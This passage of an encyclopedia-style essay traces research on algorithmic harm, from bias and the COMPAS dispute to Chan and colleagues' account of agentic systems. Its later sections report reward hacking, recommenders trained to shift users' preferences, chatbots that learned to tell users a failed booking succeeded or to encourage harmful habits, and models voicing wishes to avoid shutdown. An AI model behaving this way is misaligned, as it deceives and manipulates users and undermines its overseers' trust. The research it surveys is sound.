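# Agency in algorithmic systems as a concern of AI ethics and governance

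## How algorithmic harm was described before agency became a concern

Agency, in the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a system pursues goals and affects the world without instructions on how to do so. It does not imply consciousness or moral responsibility. A program that can take the request "book me a cheaper flight", work out the steps and pay for the ticket has much more agency than a spreadsheet formula, which has almost none. Since about 2023, agency has been a distinct subject for researchers who study algorithmic systems (software that produces decisions, predictions or actions, together with the people and institutions that run it). Many of these researchers publish at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which first met in 2018. For most of the years before 2023, they worried about software that sorted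 people unfairly, often in ways that outsiders could not check.

### Bias, discrimination and secrecy

The worry is older than the boom in machine learning. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They sorted bias by where it comes from. Preexisting bias has its roots in social institutions and practices, and programmers can carry it into software without noticing. Technical bias arises from the constraints of the machine: a screen with room for only a few flights favours whichever airline the software lists first. Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance when the people using a finished product differ from those its designers had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted designers to treat freedom from bias as a mark of quality, on a level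 with reliability and accuracy. (Nissenbaum also wrote that year about the barriers computing raises to holding anyone accountable, a theme that returns in later disputes over agency.)

Machine learning changed how bias enters software. A programmer no longer has to write the rule for choosing among job applicants, because a training procedure derives one from records of past choices. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) asked how American employment law would apply. They attributed the harm to data that carries the prejudices of earlier decision makers into new decisions. They added that the resulting discrimination is almost always unintended, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court.

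Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that comes closest to fitting this case. It can make an employer liable for a practice that falls harder on a protected group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) sets out the steps. A court starts from a numerical guideline. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that regulators use as a warning line. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused. An employer whose model predicts job performance has a ready defence at the second step.

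Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve the problem either. In lecture slides titled *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) points out that accurate predictions often depend on traits correlated with protected ones, and that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much. Barocas and Selbst therefore doubted that eliminating prejudice would be enough, and called for re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

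Employment law covers jobs, but people also objected to software that played no part in deciding who got a job, loan or flat. In 2013, for example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest". To cover such cases, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others proposed a distinction around 2017 between allocational and representational harms, which became standard. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) says that an allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly among social groups, and that a representational harm arises when a system represents some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

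Researchers found the distinction between allocational and representational harms easier to cite than to apply. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language software and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive, of which only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. Most of the others measured something more accessible, such as stereotyped word associations, and speculated about the effect on hiring. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and to work with the communities affected. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) applies both categories to newer systems and notes that representational harms can contribute to allocational ones.

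Opacity is a different complaint from unfairness, since a person can object to a secret decision even when it is fair. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine-learning systems. A court order can end deliberate secrecy but does little about the third source, because a model with a very large number of learned parameters may remain unintelligible even after its owner has published them all.

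### The COMPAS risk score

The field's best-known argument is over COMPAS, a case that involved both bias and opacity. COMPAS is a set of scores, sold by the American company Northpointe (now equivant), that estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The software calculates them from the answers to 137 questions, which defendants give or officials take from criminal records. Northpointe would not disclose the calculations, according to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the tool famous.

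The figures are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica counted everyone above 4 as higher risk and checked who had been booked into jail for a new offence within two years. For 7,214 people it had a full two years of records. The results for the two largest groups were these:

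| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new offence, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new offence, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New offence, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New offence, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False-negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend that the software had placed in the higher-risk group. It was 805 out of 1,795 for black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who went on to reoffend, was much more common among white defendants. ProPublica also found that, after adjusting for age, gender, prior crimes and later reoffending, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score.

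Northpointe (now equivant) replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica had picked the wrong statistics, because error rates of this kind ignore differences in base rates, the proportion of each group who reoffend. The company preferred to ask whether a higher-risk score means the same thing for everyone who receives one, and the last row of the table suggests that it roughly does. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whichever group they belonged to. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both findings in the Broward data, the second approximately, and also confirmed that the error rates were far apart.

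So each side had its numbers right. What Chouldechova added was a proof that they could hardly have come out otherwise. Take a group in which a proportion *p* reoffends. The software flags some of those people correctly, and their share of the whole group is *p* times (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false-negative rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who never reoffend, a share 1 − *p* of the group, gives the false-positive rate:

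FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In Broward County, *p* was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent for both groups, the formula would give false-positive rates of about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. A designer can close that gap only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

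Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that express a probability. They required scores to be calibrated within each group. They also required the average score of people who reoffend, *x*, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of people who do not, *y*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Many values of *x* and *y* satisfy this equation for a single base rate, but for two different base rates the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The conditions can therefore all hold only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that relaxing them slightly barely helps. The theorem also covers scores assigned by human officials.

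The choice of standard determines who bears the mistakes. Chouldechova shows this with a simple sentencing policy that gives everybody above the cutoff the harsher of two penalties. Using ProPublica's error rates and penalties ten months apart, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve on average about two months more than white defendants.

The data have also been criticised. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more serious problem is that everyone in the dispute used arrests to measure reoffending, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. If police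 arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates on which Northpointe's defence relies are in doubt.

### Context, malfunction and the catalogue of harms

Selbst and colleagues thought the argument over formulas had left out most of what matters. A judge, not a score alone, decides at a first hearing whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and fairness is a property of that outcome. They described five "abstraction traps", errors computer scientists make by drawing a system's boundary around the software and its data. In the framing trap, a developer guarantees that a tool's thresholds keep racial disparity below some limit, but the guarantee fails because judges follow the recommendation only sometimes. In the portability trap, a developer reuses a tool built for one court or line of work in another where fairness concerns differ.

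The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the concept it is meant to capture. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so no measure of outcomes can capture the difference. The ripple effect trap is to forget that a tool changes the people around it. A judge who sees a score every day may come to defer to it or resent it, and a score for dangerousness can push aside other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, that nobody has quantified. In what Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap, developers start from the technology and never ask whether anyone should build it.

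They propose widening the boundary to include at least one social element, such as the judge or the court's incentives, along with the technical ones. They concede that including everything would lose the benefits of abstraction. The practical weakness of this approach is that how much context is enough remains a matter of judgement. A study of how judges respond to scores may also take years, while an auditor can compute a false-positive rate in an afternoon.

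All of this work assumed that the software worked. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, thought this assumption was often false. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. Asking whether such a system distributes its accusations fairly skips the question of whether it works at all. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

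Raji and colleagues went through a public repository of more than 800 AI controversies and picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into four families:

- Impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- Engineering failures. The Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for cheating in British English-language tests, and classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the method.
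- Failures after deployment, as when police in Las Vegas fed unsuitable photographs into nearly half of a year's facial-recognition searches.
- Failures of communication, which include selling a product for a purpose it cannot reliably serve.

If a product does not work, there are no benefits to weigh against its harms, and consumer law already applies. Raji and colleagues point to the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against misleading claims without proving intent to deceive. Their argument reached governments through the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces the taxonomy. The 283 cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the repository collects controversies and the researchers kept only those that involved a malfunction.

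Raji and colleagues also, in passing, called the fear of an autonomous agent escaping human control "extremely premature", because it presupposes an industry able to make systems carry out any clearly stated objective. Their cases all date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the remark is best read as a judgement on the systems of that period.

By 2022, the field had so many terms for harm that most practitioners could not keep track of them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms they described into five types. Two of these, representational and allocative harms, were already familiar. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system performs worse for some groups, as speech recognition does for some speakers. Interpersonal harms occur when technology damages relations between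 people, for instance by making stalking easier. Social system harms affect whole societies, through misinformation or damage to the environment. In this account, harm always results from design choices combined with existing inequalities of power. The proposed remedy is to anticipate harms, and the paper is written for product developers who know little about them and need a list to work through before release.

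The list's strength is its breadth, though it partly reflects how they searched. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" because those ideas had dominated the machine-learning literature since 2017. They also warn that a list can narrow its users' imagination. In *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) made a similar complaint about AI governance at large, where "surveillance, bias, and opacity" had become the watchwords and there were correspondingly few remedies.

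### From outputs to automated decisions

Most of these researchers had the same kind of event in mind. Software produces an output about a person, such as a risk score, a fraud flag or a ranking of résumés, and an institution acts on it. An auditor then compares many such outputs across groups or against what later happened, and reports a disparity or an error rate. Blodgett and colleagues found that nearly all of the 146 papers they reviewed looked for bias in a system's predictions, that many also looked for it in the training data, and that few examined other decisions made in building and deploying the system. Kleinberg and colleagues state that in their examples the estimate is an input to a larger decision-making process.

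The pattern has exceptions. Selbst and colleagues studied the institution more than the output, and several of the interpersonal and societal harms Shelby describes do not come from a single decision. Still, ProPublica could make its table only because each defendant had one score and one recorded outcome. It is harder to tabulate the behavior of a system that takes forty steps toward a goal, each depending on the last.

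Research on automated decision-making came closest to the later concern with agency, because it dealt with cases where the institution's role in the decision had shrunk to almost nothing. Automated decision-making is the use of algorithms to make decisions about people without human intervention, in fields such as health care, public services and the courts. Human intervention can be absent in practice even when formal procedures provide for it. In 2011, Idaho began building a formula to set assistance limits for Medicaid recipients with disabilities. After recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state calculated the allowances and was told that the method was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced disclosure and showed that the developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors. Recipients could appeal, but the officials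 who handled appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result, as Raji and colleagues recount.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), the FAccT paper that put agency on the field's agenda, presents itself as a continuation of this research and expects many of the same diffuse and delayed harms. It names two differences. First, it focuses on systems that are given a task without detailed instructions for carrying it out, whereas Idaho's formula did only the arithmetic its developers had specified. Second, it looks ahead to systems that make chains of decisions over long periods in open-ended environments. Chan and colleagues wrote that research on automated decision-making had passed over such systems because few had yet reached the public, which is no longer true.

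Operating without a human is therefore not enough for agency as Chan and colleagues use the term. Many factory robots run for long stretches without an operator. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but say they lack agency, because everything they do stays within the factory and affects only the product they are making.

### Technical terms

The systems that prompted the new concern come from two lines of engineering, one of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions that change its surroundings, receives a number called a reward after each action, and over many trials adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Engineers call the program an agent and everything outside it the environment, however simple either may be. They specify the reward but not the behaviour, so training can produce behaviour they did not want. Chan and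 colleagues mention a related risk with programs that only predict what users will like. Depending on how developers train it, such a program may shift users' interests instead of predicting them better.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it continues with a likely answer. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions. On its own, the model produces only text. With tool use, it writes a command in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code, and separate software runs it and returns the result as more text. WebGPT, an early example from OpenAI, could search the web this way.

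An agent built on a language model repeats that cycle. A user states a goal, the model writes a first command, the surrounding software executes it, and the model chooses the next command based on the result, until it reaches the goal or hits a limit. The agent's tools determine what it can affect. It can read with a search engine, and with a mail account or a payment service it can send messages and spend money before anyone has looked at the text that triggered the action.

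## The argument that harm grows with a system's agency

A system can cause harm by succeeding at its task as well as by failing. Chan and colleagues argue that when people give software a goal and leave the method open, it may reach the goal by means that nobody chose or would have approved. The more of the method people leave open, the harder it is to foresee the consequences.

Chan and colleagues argue that developers do not fully control what a machine learning system does, because they choose an objective and a training procedure and then find out what behaviour results. A common view of software is that developers control everything a program does because an algorithm is "basically instructions fed to a computer", as Maranke Wieringa put it in a 2020 review of algorithmic accountability. Chan and colleagues accept this view for many purposes but think it misleads in machine learning.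 They use the word "agency" to draw attention to the gap in control, and hold that people remain responsible for what the system does.

Programmers never had complete control, because programs have bugs. Nissenbaum in 1996, and Cooper and others in 2022, counted bugs among the ways people lose control of software, and they included faulty modelling assumptions and poor performance as bugs. Chan and colleagues treat agency as separate from bugs. Michigan's fraud detector was faulty in this broad sense, and a better version would have made fewer false accusations. A recommender that increases viewing time by making its users more extreme has no such fault, because it does what its developers trained it to do. A better version might make its users even more extreme.

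### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, especially in combination. They give the example of writing a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, looks through their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would produce the review from the topic alone, which WebGPT could already do to some extent. The table applies each characteristic to the two systems.

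| Characteristic | Definition | Search engine | System that does the whole review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so | Low: the user decides on every query and every paper | High: the user supplies a topic |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world without a human in between | Low: the user reads the results before using any of them | Higher: it browses and writes unsupervised, though someone still reads the review |
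| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective | Can be high: engineers may train it on a score for relevance | Can be high: engineers may train it on a score for the finished review |
| Long-term planning | How far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon | Low: it can treat each query separately | Higher: what it finds in one paper affects which it opens next |

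The two systems differ little in goal-directedness but greatly in underspecification. The user of the more agentic system does not have to specify which papers are relevant, but also cannot. The same design saves the user work and reduces their control, and if the system omits an important paper, the user may never learn that it exists.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts the same four characteristics but defines planning more narrowly, as reasoning about a problem, constructing a plan and carrying it out step by step. Under the 2023 definition, a program that only makes predictions over a long horizon has the planning characteristic to some degree.

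Chan and colleagues do not say at what point a system becomes an agent. Academic fields disagree about what agency is. Psychologists look for intentions, plans and self-control, while sociologists often contrast agency with the social structures that constrain it. Comparing two systems that do the same job avoids most of that dispute, but it does not always show which has more agency, because the four characteristics are not weighted. For example, there is no definite way to rank a system that plans far ahead but asks permission for every step against one that acts freely and never plans.

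The account draws heavily on principal-agent theory, the economic study of delegation. Suppose the owner of a shop (the principal) hires a manager (the agent). The owner does not dictate every order and price (underspecification). The manager deals with suppliers and customers directly, often to achieve results months away. She also knows things the owner does not and has her own incentives, so she may run the shop in ways he would dislike. Chan and colleagues put humans in the owner's place and algorithmic systems in the manager's. Any difference between a system's objective and what people want can have an effect similar to that of the manager's incentives. Goal-directedness is closer to the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, where a rational agent selects the action it can expect to do best on its performance measure.

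Autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time without a human operator, corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Chan and colleagues call factory robots autonomous but not agentic because the robots affect only the product. This reason fits poorly with the rest of their paper, which includes game-playing programs among its increasingly agentic systems although their moves affect only a board. Underspecification, which they draw from research on automated decision-making, explains the contrast better, because engineers usually program a factory robot's movements in advance, whereas nobody tells a Go program which moves to play.

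### Delayed harm: recommenders that change their users

In this account, systemic harms pervade a society, and delayed harms appear some time after their cause. Both can come from decisions too small for anyone to contest. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States, an effect no tenant could have discovered from one quoted price.

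Their main example is the recommender system, software that chooses the next post or video a person sees. Developers have usually trained recommenders to predict immediate engagement, such as a click. Reinforcement learning lets them train for total engagement over a longer period. That creates an incentive to change users' preferences or beliefs if doing so would increase engagement.

For example, a recommender can show item A or item B at each of ten steps. Item A gets an engagement score of 0.6 every time. Item B gets 0.5 the first time, because the user does not like it much, and 0.9 every time after that, because seeing it has changed the user's taste.

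A at every step: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

B at every step: 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6

A short-sighted recommender compares 0.6 for A with 0.5 for B and shows A. This leaves the user unchanged, so the recommender makes the same choice at every later step. A recommender that plans ahead shows B, giving up 0.1 at the first step to gain 0.3 at each of the remaining nine. Planning two steps ahead is enough to favor B, which by then totals 1.4 to A's 1.2.

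Engineers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor, γ, once for each step of delay. Over ten steps, B still has the higher total reward if 0.3 × (γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) is greater than 0.1, which is true for any γ above about 0.25. Even a recommender that discounts each further step by 70 percent would still select B and so change the user. Its developers need not have intended this, because the system only has to learn in training that people who see B engage more afterwards.

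However, the short-sighted recommender is not entirely safe. If it shows B once by accident, the user still changes, and from then on the recommender gets 0.9 instead of 0.6. A recommender has to plan to accept an immediate loss for the sake of changing the user, but it can benefit from the change without planning.

The experimental support comes from simulations, some of them by researchers who later co-wrote the 2023 paper. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, which could move over ten rounds of recommendations. All the users started in roughly the same place. In two regions of the circle the researchers made users' choices less random, so a recommender could earn more engagement from people who had moved there. They trained one recommender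 to maximise engagement at each step and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise the total. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs:

| Value of the items users chose | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

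The first row shows engagement, the number a company would see, and the planning recommender scores much higher on it. Judged by the standards users had at the start, though, the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender drew users towards the same region, but much less strongly.

The last column shows a possible remedy. Carroll and colleagues added the other two measures to the objective, so that the recommender lost reward for shifting users' preferences away from what they had been or would otherwise have become. This reduced engagement by about 30 percent. A company could not apply the penalty directly because it cannot observe preferences, so the researchers trained a second model on past recommendations and choices alone and used it in place of the users. The penalised recommender still scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, compared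 with 3.36 without the penalty. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a program that gave up clicks early in a session to get more later. The program recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, to five types of simulated user. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on anything else. Drawing on studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing the other side's articles makes people more partisan. With left-wing users, the program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. It then showed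 them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which made them more partisan, and later got more reliable clicks from them as a result. It used this strategy on every type of user except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish having an incentive to tamper with users from acting on it. A recommender has the incentive if influencing opinions would increase its reward. It acts on the incentive if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. Nobody can run that comparison on a live platform, so this kind of proof is possible only in simulation.

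*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how keeping recommenders short-sighted, a seemingly simple precaution, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is change that an algorithm causes in its own data, for instance by altering who its users are or what interests them. The paper's minimal test is much like the choice between A and B. An action called "cooperate" lowers the program's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Because training counts only the present reward, the program should learn never to cooperate, and with the basic learning algorithm it almost never did.

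Adding meta-learning changed the outcome. This second layer of training runs over many copies of the program and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. A copy that happens to cooperate earns more over time, so the outer layer makes more copies of it, although no copy looks ahead. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, kept cooperating without meta-learning in three runs out of five, because it credited its current action with good conditions that its earlier actions had produced.

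Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. Meta-learning made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the audience change faster. The built-in effects would have caused some drift anyway, so the finding is about how much meta-learning adds. The researchers also tried a safeguard that moves each copy between separate environments so that it cannot benefit from changes it has caused. This worked in the minimal test but failed on the news service.

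Platforms have begun to use recommenders that plan, but it is unclear how widely. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had put reinforcement learning into live products. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) at Pinterest wrote that the use of reinforcement learning in the largest recommenders "remains scarce" because of the cost and the engineering problems. Their system, which plans within a single session, increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 percent in a live test on a video platform. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a bigger trial on a fifth of the users of the Kwai live-streaming feed, more than 20 million people, in which revenue rose by 38.64 percent. Gains like these could come from better-chosen items or from changes in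 the users, and it is impossible to determine which from engagement and revenue figures.

There is stronger evidence that feeds change people at all. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. 4,965 users completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it, probably in part because they kept following accounts it had led them to. Neither change affected party allegiance or dislike of the other party.

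This effect outlasted its cause, as Chan and colleagues had in mind, but planning probably did not produce it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the code the platform released a few months before the experiment was a standard engagement-prediction algorithm. Other studies of the same platform found effects of ranking that do not depend on planning. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that engagement-based ranking amplified hostile political posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving hostile posts up or down the feed changed people's feelings about the opposing party.

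Chan and colleagues concede that many of social media's suspected harms do not involve training over long horizons, and that the evidence for several of them is mixed. The simulations give good reason to think that planning increases harm, but the field studies do not measure by how much.

### Losing control of collective decisions

The second group of predicted harms concerns collective self-governance, a community's ability to decide together how to run itself. Officials might hand a system a whole function, such as setting taxes. Competing organisations might also gradually delegate more to systems because it saves money. Each organisation keeps the savings and bears only a small part of the collective risk, so none has much reason to stop.

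People could find it difficult to take back control. The right objective is hard to specify, and a system trained on it may still behave differently in a new environment. Explaining one decision also does little to explain a plan that involves hundreds of decisions. Chan and colleagues connect this last difficulty to political legitimacy through the philosopher Seth Lazar, who holds that the consent of people governed by a decision has moral force only if they can know why it was made. Idaho's Medicaid formula failed that requirement because the state kept it secret, but a system that sets taxes over many years might fail it even if all its code were published.

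*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) later took this line of thought much further, arguing that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) replies that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The 2023 paper assumes only that delegation keeps looking worthwhile to each party that does it, and it insists that people could decide otherwise.

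Power could also become concentrated among a few people. Burrell and Marion Fourcade wrote in 2021 of a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who gain influence by controlling algorithms. Chan and colleagues expect agency to strengthen this group. Training at very large scale reliably makes systems more agentic, and industry already produced most large-scale results. More agentic systems could also do work that earlier software could not, such as running a business, and so extend their owners' influence. This prediction partly conflicts with the fear that all humans will lose power, because here the owners keep it, although everyone else loses influence in both cases.

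### Harms nobody has identified yet

Chan and colleagues also expected harms that they could not describe in advance, and discussed two kinds of behaviour that might cause them. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits its reward signal in a way its designers did not foresee. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to maximise its score left the course and drove in circles indefinitely, scoring highly without finishing the race. Larger models and longer training can abruptly increase reward hacking, because a more capable system is better at finding loopholes.

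Language models can do something similar when the reward is a person's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. One chatbot used a travel-booking tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when they heard about it. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea.

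In another test, the chatbot played a therapist, and only 2 percent of users would reward it for encouraging harmful habits. It learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage their habits, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than before. Language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users' ratings are not always representative of real people's. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the manipulation came much more from pursuing a measurable objective than from long-term planning.

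The other worrying behaviour is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are useful as steps towards something else. Money and influence over people help with so many ends that systems with very different objectives might all seek them. Chan and colleagues worried that a system might therefore manipulate or threaten people without being instructed to. They had little evidence in 2023, though Perez and others had found that further reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid being shut down. Expressing a goal is different from pursuing it, as Chan and colleagues noted, and only tests of agents that can act will show whether one leads to the other.

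### Why they expected more agency

This argument matters little unless highly agentic systems leave the laboratory. Chan and colleagues pointed to a decade of progress in reinforcement learning, which before 2013 worked mainly in simple settings. By early 2023, programs had collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations and had matched human players at Diplomacy, a board game that involves negotiating in ordinary language. Companies were using such methods to cool data centres and manage supply chains, and AutoGPT, which chains together many calls to a language model, was available to the public.

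The paper predicted that commercial pressure would continue the trend. A more agentic system needs less human labour. It can also consider solutions that a person would not have thought of, as when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that baffled observers. The same freedom makes such systems hard to predict. Armed forces may fear falling behind rivals whose systems do not wait for human decisions. Researchers want discoveries and prestige. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, believed that governments would use AI to terrorise people, but said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The regulation then under discussion in Europe and Britain dealt with particular uses of AI and did not restrict the development of agentic systems.

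Agency might also increase without anyone intending it. Developers trained language models to predict text and later found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question greatly improved the models' sequential reasoning, which is useful in long tasks. Chan and colleagues call this kind of unplanned increase emergent agency.

Chan and colleagues considered two objections to their forecast that AI systems would become more agentic. The first was that AI researchers had been too optimistic before, and the language models of 2023 planned badly. They replied that no breakthrough was necessary, because scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computation used to train it, suggested that larger versions of existing systems would be more agentic. The second was that evidence from Raji and colleagues that much deployed AI does not work ought to discourage buyers. Chan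 and colleagues replied that hype and investment had kept companies deploying faulty systems regardless. Later events have supported both replies. By early 2025 there were enough agentic systems for *The AI Agent Index* to catalogue, and only 19.4 percent of those it covered disclosed a formal safety policy.

A more fundamental objection is that the whole argument rests on techno-determinism, the view that technical progress is inevitable and is the force that shapes society. If progress is inevitable, there is little point in blaming or regulating developers. Another part of the objection is that determinists neglect the social structures through which technology does harm. Chan and colleagues reply that a person can campaign to ban a technology and still study how to limit the damage in case the campaign fails. They admit that such studies can make the technology seem inevitable, and recommend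 careful framing.

That reply defends the researchers' conduct more than their forecast. The forecast itself contains a better defence, since most of the pressures it lists are human decisions about investment, weapons and law, which people can change. Emergent agency is the exception, though people still decide to train the larger model.

### Proposed remedies

Audits, the usual tool of fairness research, work less well for highly agentic systems because auditors generally examine systems already in use, when it may be too late. Chan and colleagues suggest running small experiments and simulations before release. They caution that a harm that appears in a simulation calls for further study, but the absence of harm does not show that the system is safe. They also want developers to publish documents that record what a system appears to be optimising, and researchers to develop measures of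 agency, so that others can check whether harm increases with agency.

Their legal proposals are more ambitious. Governments could track and limit the computing power used for training, which would slow the growth of agency but pose some risk to privacy. A regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration could examine each algorithm before release, as the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed in 2017. Democratic control over training data would provide another check.

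The proposal most closely tied to the paper's argument is to set a threshold of agency above which the law could forbid a system's use in sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. This would cover a general-purpose agent before anyone had shown that it caused a particular harm. Regulators would have to reduce four characteristics to a single cut-off, but the paper neither weights the characteristics nor specifies where the cut-off should lie. The paper does not include social media among the sectors it names, and an ordinary engagement-prediction feed like Twitter's would probably fall below the threshold anyway.

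## How agency moved from a conference paper to official guidance

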